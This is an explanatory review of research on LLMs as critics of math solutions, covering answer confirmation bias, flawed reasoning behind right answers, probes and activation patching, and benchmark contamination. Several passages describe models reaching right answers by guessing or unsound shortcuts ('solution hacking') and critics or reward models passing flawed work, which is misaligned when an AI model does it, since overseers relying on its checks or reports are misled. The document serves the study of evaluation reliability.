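Weak writers make mistakes that are easier to see. Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two random picks from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted this case among the even sums and concluded that the probability was 1. A reader can catch this contradiction without knowing that the answer is 13/18. Zhou and colleagues had a model classify errors in 98,782 wrong solutions. Contradictions, basic arithmetic slips and missing final answers were less common with stronger writers.

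The critics' treatment of correct solutions also suggests deference. On the same problems, they accepted somewhat more of the correct solutions by stronger writers. Correct solutions to a problem all have the same final answer, so a re-solver's acceptance rate shouldn't depend on who wrote them. The critics must have been responding to something in the working or the way it was written.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found a similar preference in eight models that judged pairs of answers to mathematics problems. The judges tended to choose the stronger model's answer even when it was wrong. Simple features of the language, such as short sequences of parts of speech, predicted about 70% of their choices, so a judge could make most of the same choices without following the mathematics. This doesn't prove that these judges used those features, because a stronger model's style occurs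 together with its sounder reasoning.

When Zhou and colleagues required Qwen2.5-72B to solve the problem first and refer to its own solution when judging, it still caught fewer of the strong writers' mistakes. But the prompt already contained the solution under review, so the critic's own attempt may have followed that solution.

A cleaner test would record the critic's own answer before showing it the solution. A critic that accepts a wrong solution after answering correctly has deferred to the solver, while one that had already reached the same wrong answer shares the solver's mistake. The average rejection rates that Zhou and colleagues report can't distinguish these cases.

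A better solver may be little help in checking a strong model's work. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong solutions. When weaker models wrote the solutions, GPT-4o was clearly the better filter, but its advantage shrank as the writers got stronger. For the strongest writers, neither critic raised the share of correct solutions by more than about ten percentage points.

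### Comparing problems within one model

General strength can't explain a link between solving and judging within a single model. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) looked for such a link in *No Free Labels*. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, a model's performance as a judge changes significantly with whether it can answer the question itself. Some of the questions in *No Free Labels* have no single short answer to match, such as a request to compare three accounting methods for reporting an ownership interest. On a question like this, knowing the subject would help a judge even if it never compared its own answer with the one shown.

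*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 400 GSM8K and 400 MATH items from ProcessBench. The models first tried to solve each problem, then separately looked for the first incorrect step in the solution supplied by the benchmark. Both models were 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate as critics on problems they had solved than on problems they had not, and the difference was statistically significant in every case.

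These effects are large, but there is good reason to doubt that they measure what they appear to. GPT-5 solved 97.4% of the GSM8K problems but supposedly only 30.5% of the MATH problems, barely more than GPT-4's 29.8%. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, solved 426 of 500 MATH problems on a single attempt. The most likely explanation for GPT-5's score is a fault in how the study marked the answers.

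The fault may lie in how a program reads the notation. GSM8K answers are plain numbers, while many MATH answers are fractions or expressions that a program can fail to recognise. One of the MATH problems that GPT-4 supposedly failed has the answer 21/43.

The step numbers also look wrong. One solution for tan 315° includes the claim that in the fourth quadrant "the sine is positive and the cosine is negative", which reverses the signs. GPT-4 quoted and corrected this claim, but got no credit because it placed the error in step 3 and the human label is step 2. ProcessBench counts steps from zero, so GPT-4 had probably counted from one.

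If this happened throughout, it would explain why the two models got credit for only 4.7% to 10.0% of the erroneous solutions. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct got 15.5% on GSM8K in the original ProcessBench tests. Error-free solutions would be unaffected, because their label is −1 however one counts the steps. The two models' accuracy on those was 72.9% to 97.1%.

### The mix of solutions can create the gap

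Because accuracy is so high on error-free solutions and so low on erroneous ones, a group's score depends mostly on how many of its solutions are error-free. Easier problems tend to have more error-free solutions, and a model tends to solve the easier problems. It could therefore score better on the problems it solved even if solving them didn't improve its judgement.

On GSM8K, GPT-4 correctly judged 91.2% of the error-free solutions and 4.7% of the erroneous ones. Suppose these rates were the same whether or not it had solved the problem. If 51% of the solutions to problems it had solved were error-free, its accuracy on that group would be 0.51 × 91.2 + 0.49 × 4.7, or about 48.8%. If 2% of the solutions to problems it hadn't solved were error-free, its accuracy on those would be about 6.4%. The reported figures are 48.6% and 6.6%. The table gives the shares of error-free solutions that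 would reproduce all the reported gaps in this way.

| Model and source | Accuracy if solved | Accuracy if unsolved | Error-free share needed, solved | Error-free share needed, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 48.6% | 6.6% | 51% | 2% |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 50.2% | 16.1% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5% | 23.0% | 82% | 21% |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5% | 24.6% | 79% | 22% |

The GSM8K mixes are plausible. GPT-4 failed only about 20 of the 400 problems in each run, and other models probably found the same problems hard, so few of the solutions to them would be error-free. But the calculation doesn't prove that the mix caused the gap. GPT-4 could also have judged both kinds of solution less accurately on the problems it failed, which would fit the published averages too.

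The MATH mixes are more extreme, and would result if the marking program used the final answer of each supplied solution as the key. Zhang and colleagues describe each ProcessBench item as containing a problem, a solution and a step label, but no separate reference answer. About half of the supplied answers are wrong, so with this key even a perfect solver would score only about 50%, and less if the program also misread some notation.

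Almost all the "solved" problems would then be ones whose supplied solution ends in the right answer. On MATH, 81% of such solutions are error-free, close to the 79% and 82% implied by the table. This is a conjecture, and an unusually easy set of solved problems could give a similar mix. The researchers have published their processed data, so others can test the conjecture.

A sounder analysis would compare the critic's performance on problems it solved and problems it didn't, separately for error-free and erroneous solutions and within narrow bands of difficulty. Other models' success rates can measure difficulty, so that the bands don't depend on whether the critic itself solved the problem. Better still, a benchmark could include one error-free and one erroneous solution to every problem, so that the mix would be the same for solved and unsolved problems.

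Separating the solutions this way would also make it easier to tell re-solving from step checking. A pure re-solver accepts error-free solutions only to problems it has solved, so its gap on error-free solutions should be very large. A step checker's gap should be smaller, because it can confirm steps it wouldn't have found itself.

Zhang and colleagues describe one case of this second kind. The problem asks how many hours someone spends on meditation and yoga over four weeks if they meditate for 15 minutes twice a day and do an hour of yoga five days a week. GPT-4 got it wrong when working alone, but accepted a correct solution that added 14 hours of meditation to 20 hours of yoga. It may have checked the arithmetic or accepted it without checking. If it had compared the total with its own wrong answer, it would have rejected the solution.

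### When solving and judging come apart

Zhao and colleagues report the opposite mismatch, with strong problem-solving but weak judgement. They built a small test from reasoning problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the correct solutions but rejected only 31.0% of the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 89.6% and rejected 22.5%. Their balanced accuracies were about 0.54 and 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview did much better, accepting every correct solution and rejecting 68.8% of the wrong ones.

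These results don't show how well the same models solve the same problems. The researchers hand-picked the items from the cases left over after Gemini 1.5 Pro had searched for solutions and judged them. This selection favors persuasive mistakes and may favor problems that GPT-4o and Claude can't solve either, so comparing these scores with the models' results on ordinary problem sets exaggerates the mismatch.

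The search experiments are better evidence that a model's ability to judge solutions can exceed its ability to solve problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and then judged them, giving each surviving candidate 50 separate verdicts. It was prompted to rewrite the solution as a theorem with supporting proofs and scan these for errors. The solution with the highest average score became the final answer.

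If Gemini had judged by re-solving, a solution's average score would have reflected how often Gemini reached the same answer on its own. The most common answer would usually have won, so judging would have done no better than a majority vote among the 200 solutions. The results on MATH roughly fit this, with judging getting 457 of 500 problems right and the vote 460. But judging got 94 of 140 logic and spatial puzzles right, compared with 75 for the vote, and seven of 15 problems on an American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) paper, compared with four. These figures leave out a final step in which Gemini compared the leading solutions directly, which raised all three judging scores.

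On one AIME problem, only one of Gemini's 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. A re-solving critic would almost always have rejected 601. But Gemini gave the correct solution an average score of 0.98, and gave none of the solutions that answered 1 more than 0.36. The longer judging prompt may have made Gemini a somewhat better solver, but it is unlikely to have raised its success rate from one in 200 to nearly 100%. More probably, Gemini recognised a sound argument that it could seldom produce.

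A model can therefore judge much better than it solves, at least with a careful prompt and many attempts. But solving ability is still relevant to checking. Someone who knows that the cosine is positive in the fourth quadrant can use that fact both to calculate tan 315° and to find the error in a solution that says the cosine is negative there. Across many problems, that kind of knowledge would make solving and critique scores rise together, even for a critic that never compared final answers, and re-solving would produce the same correlation.

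The tan 315° solution distinguishes between the two explanations because its final answer, −1, is correct. A critic that relied on the answer would have accepted the solution, but GPT-4 found the false claim about the signs.

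## What happens when wrong reasoning ends in the right answer?

The tan 315° solution is one example of a right answer reached through a false step. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built 1,001 solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning to test whether critics notice the flaws. They attribute many of the failures to what they call answer confirmation bias, in which a critic that can easily reach the right answer, and then finds it in the solution, approves the reasoning too readily. This bias is broader than re-solving, since a critic may read every step and still excuse the flaws because the answer is right.

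### Four ways to spoil a solution

The team took problems with trusted solutions from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, introduced one of four flaws, and checked the results by hand.

| Flaw | How the team made it | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Removed a fact from the problem, so the solution relies on something the problem doesn't state | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
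| Missing step | Deleted a step that the argument needs | 228 |
| Circular argument | Had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write a solution that asserts the answer in grand language without deriving it | 256 |

Critics graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant entirely correct. The researchers counted a 3 as acceptance and any lower grade as rejection. The prompt included six graded examples. One had its steps scrambled and got a 1, and another added facts that weren't in the problem and got a 0. None had a deleted step, although the grading rules listed "logical leaps" as a fault that earned a 1.

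There were also two control sets of 861 solutions each, in which the answer and the reasoning agree. One set contains the original sound solutions. For the other, Gemini 3 Flash wrote solutions with a wrong answer and a plausible error, such as an arithmetic slip or a misreading of the problem. Critics might have recognised Gemini's style, so the team had it write 240 more that imitated the original solutions. Five critics each still rejected between 88.8% and 99.6% of these.

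The flawed control set has a weakness, because its errors differ in kind from those in the main set. Its arithmetic slips make individual lines false, but the reasoning in a shuffled or shortened solution can be flawed even when every line is true. A critic that checked each line by itself, ignoring order and completeness, would do well on both control sets and badly on nearly half of the main set, even if the final answer had no influence on it.

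### What the critics caught

Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, accepted at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. When a solution reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, OpenAI's o1 rejected it only 25.2% of the time, compared with 51.6% for GPT 5, 53.7% for DeepSeek R1, 78.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine. The other four scored between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini. The paper's abstract gives 52%, GPT 5's score, as the lowest for frontier models. The first version's abstract gave 48%.

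A pure re-solver would still reject some of these items, because a critic that tries to solve a problem will fail if a necessary fact is missing. A re-solver that solves 95% of the intact problems would reject all 258 items with a missing premise and 5% of the others, or about 29% of the whole set. The result for o1 is close to this. The other eight models rejected far more, so they must have responded to something besides the final answer.

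The kinds of flaw they caught also don't fit pure re-solving. The nine models detected most of the circular arguments, many of them struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. The researchers give exact rejection rates for three models with openly available weights:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
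| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |

A critic that re-solved the problem would accept the circular arguments, since they end in the right answer. The pattern seems to fit a critic better if it reads line by line, objects to empty or unsupported claims, and accepts true lines even if they are out of order or incomplete.

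Process reward models also often missed wrong reasoning when the answer was right. The team tested three of them, along with Jev, a model that grades the solution as a whole. The four models rejected 41.6% to 67.8% of the items with right answers but wrong reasoning. They caught 74% to 91% of the circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of the missing steps.

Two of the reward models score each step using only the text up to that point, so seeing the right answer at the end can't explain why they miss a gap in the middle of a solution. Sun and colleagues suggest that these models may give too little weight to earlier steps when judging a new one. The researchers also suspect the training labels. Developers often label a step automatically by having a language model complete the solution many times from that point and counting how many completions reach the right answer. A strong model can repair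 a gap as it continues, so a step that doesn't follow may still get a high score. In that case, the reward models would have learned to prefer right answers during training. The researchers haven't tested either explanation.

A group of 195 American adults also did the task, using only grade-school problems. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of their problems, accepted 83.1% of the sound solutions, and rejected 80.3% of the solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with right answers but wrong reasoning. Their accuracy was only 6.3 percentage points lower when grading this last kind of solution than when solving problems, while GPT 5's was more than 40 points lower.

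The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which also had to grade solutions to harder competition problems and did worse on those. Claude Fable 5 still beat the human participants on both sound and flawed solutions. People took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem, while the models wrote more when grading the flawed solutions than when solving. Sun and colleagues relate this difference to a theory that people evolved to be wary of misleading arguments, whereas developers train reasoning models mainly to reach right answers. Their experiments don't test whether the training causes the difference.

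### Is a shuffled or shortened solution wrong?

People did little better than chance on missing steps. They may have overlooked the gaps or not considered them mistakes. In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The solution says that he has 40 miles left after the first stop and so travels 25 miles between the stops, but it leaves out the subtraction 40 − 15. DeepSeek R1 detected the omission, attributed it to the student doing the subtraction mentally, and gave the solution a 3, as plenty of teachers would.

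Researchers disagree about whether missing justification is an error. The ProcessBench annotators counted it as one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled a step in a physics solution as wrong only if it made a false claim, so a plausible claim with its proof left out didn't count as an error.

Leniency doesn't explain everything, though. A critic that considered a gap minor could have given a 2, but most of the models rarely used that grade. In their study of activations, Sun and colleagues also used a blunter prompt that told the open models to mark any solution with logical gaps or leaps as incorrect, even if its answer was right. The models still accepted many of the flawed solutions.

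The shuffled solutions are harder to defend under the prompt's rules, since scrambled work gets a 1 in one of its examples. But the damage from shuffling varies. In another problem, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days, and a solution can work out his Monday and Tuesday hours in either order. The shuffled version also begins by adding 22 and 11 before explaining where either number comes from, which is worse, though both explanations appear later.

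A critic could also become too strict about form. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models as step checkers on linear equations and found that models that did well on standard solutions often failed on valid but unusual ones. Training a critic to reject unfamiliar arrangements could make this worse.

Some of the scores depend heavily on how one answers this question. The set contains 514 circular arguments and missing premises, and GPT 5 rejected about 517 items, so the published total is consistent with it catching all 514 and accepting nearly every shuffled or shortened solution. The case against o1 is stronger, because it rejected only about 252 items and so accepted at least half of the circular arguments and missing premises.

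### What the critics wrote

To look for the cause of these failures, Sun and colleagues first examined the critics' chains of thought, or summaries where the developer doesn't release the full text. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 label each one as "independent solving" or "step tracing", which roughly correspond to re-solving and step checking. Haiku also recorded whether the critic missed the flaw, noticed something odd but explained it away, or rejected the solution because of the flaw.

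When a solution reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, critics solved the problem independently in a substantial share of transcripts. They did the same when the answer was wrong, but then they almost never explained flaws away. The researchers take this as a sign that a right answer encourages critics to excuse flaws. The flaws also differed between the two groups, which could explain the pattern, since a false sum is harder to excuse than an omitted line.

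The labels are rough. When the researchers annotated 100 transcripts by hand, their labels matched Haiku's in 73 cases for the method and 75 for the treatment of the flaw, which they report as 74% agreement overall. Haiku labeled 47 transcripts as independent solving, while the researchers gave that label to 38, including only 29 of Haiku's 47. Labels assigned at random at these rates would match about half the time.

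Haiku's instructions define independent solving as solving the problem, matching the answer, "and then" glossing over the student's reasoning, so any link between independent solving and missed flaws is partly true by definition. A critic that solves the problem first and then checks each step carefully doesn't fit either label.

The paper's lead example isn't a case of re-solving, even by Haiku's labels. Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, and a student uses circular reasoning and a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that he has 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave the solution a 3. Haiku classed the evaluation as step tracing with a forced excuse, because Astra credited the student with an equation the student hadn't written. But the student did write that 20 and its double make 60, which is a correct check of the answer, so Astra's reading was generous but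 not absurd.

Jake's shuffled solution raises the opposite problem. GPT-5.4 recalculated every value, called the order "not ideal", and found no real logical flaw. Haiku recorded this as missing the flaw completely, although GPT-5.4 had clearly noticed the scrambled order and decided it didn't matter.

### What the activations show

A transcript may not reflect the computation that produced the verdict, so the team studied the activations of GPT-oss-20B and three Qwen3 models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a solution's reasoning was valid from the model's activations at the end of the solution. The training examples were sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected.

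The probe for GPT-oss-20B was right about 89% of the time on new examples of these two kinds, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. The researchers then trained probes for successive points in the model's written evaluation. For the wrongly accepted solutions, the estimated probability of validity started at about 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. Sun and colleagues conclude that a valid answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

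That conclusion goes too far. In the training examples, the validity of the reasoning always matched the model's verdict, so the probe could have learned to predict the verdict instead. It would then label every accepted solution valid, which is roughly what happened. The probe had also seen relatively few examples of the flaws on which it later failed. By the rejection rates above, about three-quarters of the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B rejected were circular or lacked a premise, while about three-quarters of those it accepted were shuffled or shortened.

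Another probe, trained on all three groups of solutions, recognised 84% to 93% of the shuffled solutions as invalid, although the models had rejected only 17% to 50% of them. It also recognised 57% to 70% of the solutions with missing steps, while the models had rejected 14% to 41%. Across all the solutions that GPT-oss-20B wrongly accepted, this kind of probe did no better than chance, but by the published rates it must have recognised at least 79% of the shuffled ones.

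The activations often contained a signal that the steps were out of order, and the model accepted the solution anyway. The researchers think the bias acts after the model detects the disorder and before it gives a verdict. But the result would be the same if the model detected the disorder and didn't classify it as a mistake.

### Changing the answer by one

The last analysis tests whether the right answer helped flawed solutions get accepted. The team took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made copies with the whole-number answer raised by one, from *N* to *N* + 1. They ran the model on each copy and recorded its activations at the answer, then ran it on the original solution with those activations patched in. If the right answer had helped, some verdicts should flip to "incorrect". The table shows how many did, along with the effect of changing the answer in the text instead.

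| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations patched at every layer | Activations patched at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The flip rates didn't differ significantly between the kinds of flaw. Sun and colleagues conclude that the valid answer is a cause of the wrong verdicts, though not the only one.

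The answer clearly affects the verdict, but it would affect a step checker's verdict too, because replacing the right answer also adds a new mistake to the solution. Jake's solution calculates 52 − 33 = 19. If only the final answer is changed to 20, the solution contradicts itself, and if the subtraction is changed to match, the equation is false. Either way, a critic that had read every line and accepted the scrambled order would now have a real error to report.

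In one of the paper's examples, GPT-oss-20B first accepted a circular solution to an algebra problem as wordy but essentially correct. After patching, it rejected the solution because a coefficient in the last line was 22 instead of 21. It had worked out the expression itself and compared the two, as a re-solver would, but anyone checking that line would have to do the same calculation. The model's objection also had nothing to do with the circular argument.

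Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of the solutions after their answers became wrong, whereas a re-solver that got the right answers would have rejected them all. In another patched example, firefighters have raised $2,100 of their $6,300 goal in three hours, so they need nine hours in total. GPT-oss-20B still called the patched answer of 10 correct. Some of these failures may reflect a general readiness to accept solutions, which *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls positivity bias. The paper notes that this bias appears in several settings, including when models check their own work.

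The experiment used only solutions that the models had accepted, so a verdict could change only from accept to reject. Patching in activations from another correct version of the answer, such as the same number written in words, would show how many verdicts change because of the patching itself.

Yeadon and colleagues left each solution unchanged and varied the answer that critics were told was correct. Seven critics judged 82 physics solutions with wrong answers. When the prompt certified a solution's own wrong answer as correct, the critics reported errors 66 percentage points less often than when it certified the true answer, and 39 points less often than when it gave no answer.

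In 177 of these cases, a critic working without an answer had identified the exact location of the first error. When the false answer was certified as correct, the critic passed the same solution in 98 of those cases. A matching answer can evidently make critics disregard errors they can find, which is the core of the claim about answer confirmation bias. However, these critics had been told to trust the answer, so the effect may be weaker when a critic has only its own calculation to rely on.

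### How often this happens without being built

The items in the main set are artificial, and few students would submit a randomly shuffled solution. But ProcessBench contains many naturally occurring solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Later studies of difficult problems also find such solutions often, though their standards differ.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems with definite answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and each judgement went through three rounds of review. The models got 117 answers right, but the reasoning behind only 58 of them (49.6%) was sound. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the models' 13 right answers had sound reasoning.

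The standard was strict, since any logical gap or unjustified conclusion made a solution unsound. Among the flawed solutions in the whole collection, which also included proofs, 59.8% contained logical fallacies and 34.1% relied on guessing, such as assuming that a pattern seen in a few examples continued. Guo and colleagues also write that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from OpenMathReasoning, which developers use for training, were flawed. But their results table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning, so the share with flawed reasoning should be 42.3%.

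Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for a different fault, which they call solution hacking. A model hacks a problem if it reaches the answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula where the problem calls for a derivation. They used a panel of language models to check solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for this fault. Among all solutions, including those with wrong answers, the panel flagged 2.2% for easy problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Among solutions with right answers to the competition and exam problems, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1, with the other nine models between 11% and 29%.

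The panel agreed with human experts on about 75% of a test sample. It missed 39% of the hacks the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. The panel did undercount hacks in their sample, where experts found hacking in 35% of solutions. But with the same error rates, it would overcount wherever the real share was below about 30%, because there would be more clean solutions to flag by mistake. The 2.2% figure for easy problems suggests that false alarms are rarer there, so the true figures for the harder sets could be higher or lower than reported.

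A hacked solution need not contain a wrong step. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the final multiplication proves the answer, and a good step checker should accept the solution.

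In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues studied, how often a right answer came with wrong reasoning depends heavily on which errors count. Three leading models of 2026 produced 154 right answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 24 of these solutions (16%) contained a false step. In eight of the 24, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. In seven the error concerned a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of these was for a question about whether a violin resonance moves up or down when the player fits a mute. The model said "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the question was about frequency, which falls because the mute adds mass.

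Whether wrong reasoning leads to the right answer depends on the details of the problem. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) examined students who reached right answers through misconceptions and found that two types of question accounted for 71% of the cases. A student who works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and putting a minus sign in front gets −3, which is correct. The same method gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), but the correct answer is 3.

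The gap in critics' performance between right-answer and wrong-answer solutions may also be smaller when the errors weren't planted. Without access to the answers, the eight critics in the physics study caught about half of the errors in the 24 right-answer solutions and a little over 60% of those in wrong-answer solutions. The sample is small, and the errors in the two groups may differ in kind. But on questions this hard, critics often can't work out the right answer themselves, so a wrong answer is less useful to them as a sign of an error.

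## Does it matter that models have seen the problems before?

A critic may remember the answer to a hard problem that it can't solve. Many critique benchmarks still draw on GSM8K and MATH, whose problems and worked solutions are both public.

| Benchmark | Source of the problems | Source of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| CriticBench | 15 datasets, including GSM8K and MATH | Language models |
| MR-GSM8K | GSM8K: 1,418 solutions to original problems, 222 to versions that request code, 1,359 to reversed versions | MetaMath-7B |
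| ProcessBench | GSM8K (400 solutions), MATH (1,000) and two Olympiad-level sets | Twelve Qwen and Llama models |
| PRMBench | MATH, by way of PRM800K | Language models, with errors added later |
| VAIR | GSM8K (479 items) and MATH (522) | People and language models, with flaws added later |

Sun and colleagues built the VAIR set, short for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". PRM800K is a public collection of human judgements on the individual steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems. OpenAI released it for training reward models, and PRMBench altered solutions from it to introduce errors.

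MR-GSM8K changes many of its problems, but memorizing the originals can still help a model. The versions that require a solution in code keep the original answer. In the reversed versions, Zeng and colleagues hide one number and supply the original answer instead. For example, a reversed ticket problem would give the total as $50 and make the price of a child ticket the unknown. A model that memorized the original wording could recall the $7 price from it.

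### What can leak

Training data may contain a problem with its answer, a worked solution, or the label that a benchmark gives to one particular flawed solution.

A critic that remembers only the answer to a problem can re-solve the problem from memory, but it can't find the first wrong step in a solution that way.

A critic that has memorised a worked solution also has the intermediate results. If it has memorised 3 × 12 = 36 from the ticket problem, it can locate the error in Solution A and even reject Solution B, whose errors cancel out. Memorisation is most useful when the benchmark's solutions are edited versions of published ones, as in PRMBench and part of VAIR, because the critic may detect which line was changed or removed. It helps less if the solution under review uses a different method.

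A critic that has memorized the label, such as "the first error is in step 1", can get full marks without solving or checking anything. This can happen only if its training data included the benchmark or another dataset with the same solutions and labels. Careful human labelling doesn't prevent it, and neither does including solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

### New problems in the style of GSM8K

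Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for signs of memorisation by having people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private. When other annotators were shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they identified the new problem 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved about four problems in 15 minutes from either set, so the two seem equally difficult.

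Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores dropped could still reason. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned it higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but only loosely. One of the most overfitted models, a version of Mistral trained with a process reward model called Math-Shepherd, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model passed on correct GSM8K reasoning even if the problems never appeared in the training data. If so, training against a critic can leak worked solutions. Developers may also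 have overfitted their models without any leak, by collecting similar problems or choosing the model version that scored best on GSM8K.

The leading models may have seen GSM8K even though they showed no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. The researchers think that models that are strong enough can solve new problems of this kind whether or not they have memorised the old ones.

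In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers can change. Models did worse when only the numbers changed. This could be a sign of memorisation, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Zhang and colleagues had matched the size of the answers in GSM1k to those in GSM8K because earlier work found that models struggle with larger numbers.

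### Completing a question from memory

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested memory more directly by giving models the first part of a problem and checking whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. In one problem from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the task is to count the integers *n* > 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then gave the right answer, 7.

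The table gives the results when models saw the first 60% of each problem.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact completions | Llama3.1-8B: exact completions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC competition | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen's figure fell to 2.0%. This pattern is hard to explain without memorisation, since mathematical skill doesn't let a model deduce the missing half of a question.

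The test is stronger evidence that the training data contained the questions than that it contained the answers. After reconstructing a question, Qwen could have solved it in the usual way. Wu and colleagues did find organised solutions and even code in its responses, which suggests that the training data included worked solutions too. But a model can also write these for a problem it has just reconstructed.

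Remembering the problem could even make a critic worse. For some VAIR items, Sun and colleagues removed a necessary fact from the problem. A critic that remembers the original wording may fill in the fact without detecting that it is missing, reach the right answer and accept the solution, while one that doesn't would be more likely to get stuck and detect the omission. Comparing these items with similar ones based on new problems would show whether this happens.

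Wu and colleagues also use memorisation to explain why training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but did little for Llama. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. However, these problems were long calculations, often with awkward decimal answers, and the team had to give partial credit for near misses. They differed from MATH-500 in more than novelty, so the comparison can't establish that memorisation alone caused the gains.

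In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) contaminated models on purpose. They trained small models from scratch on data containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero.

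The largest of these models had only 344 million parameters and could do almost no mathematics except from memory. A larger model might need fewer copies and use what it remembers more flexibly. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that long solutions were harder to reproduce from memory than short ones, especially when sampling was more random. A critic may need to remember only the final answer to reach a verdict, so it could rely on memory even if it can't reproduce the whole solution.

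A model that can't complete the questions may still have seen them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how well detection methods worked on a model that researchers had deliberately contaminated and then trained with reinforcement learning. A method based on verbatim reproduction scored about 54% to 55%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect detection. The reported changes imply that it had scored about 53% before the reinforcement learning. A method that used a reference for comparison scored 88%. So although Wu and colleagues' high completion rates are good evidence of contamination, a low rate is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the problems.

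### When memory adds to the score

Memory adds little for a critic that could solve the problem anyway. Suppose a critic solves 95% of the problems and remembers the answers to half of the rest. It then has the right answer to 97.5% of all the problems. Under the re-solver model, with *c* at 0.1, its balanced accuracy rises only from 0.97 to 0.99.

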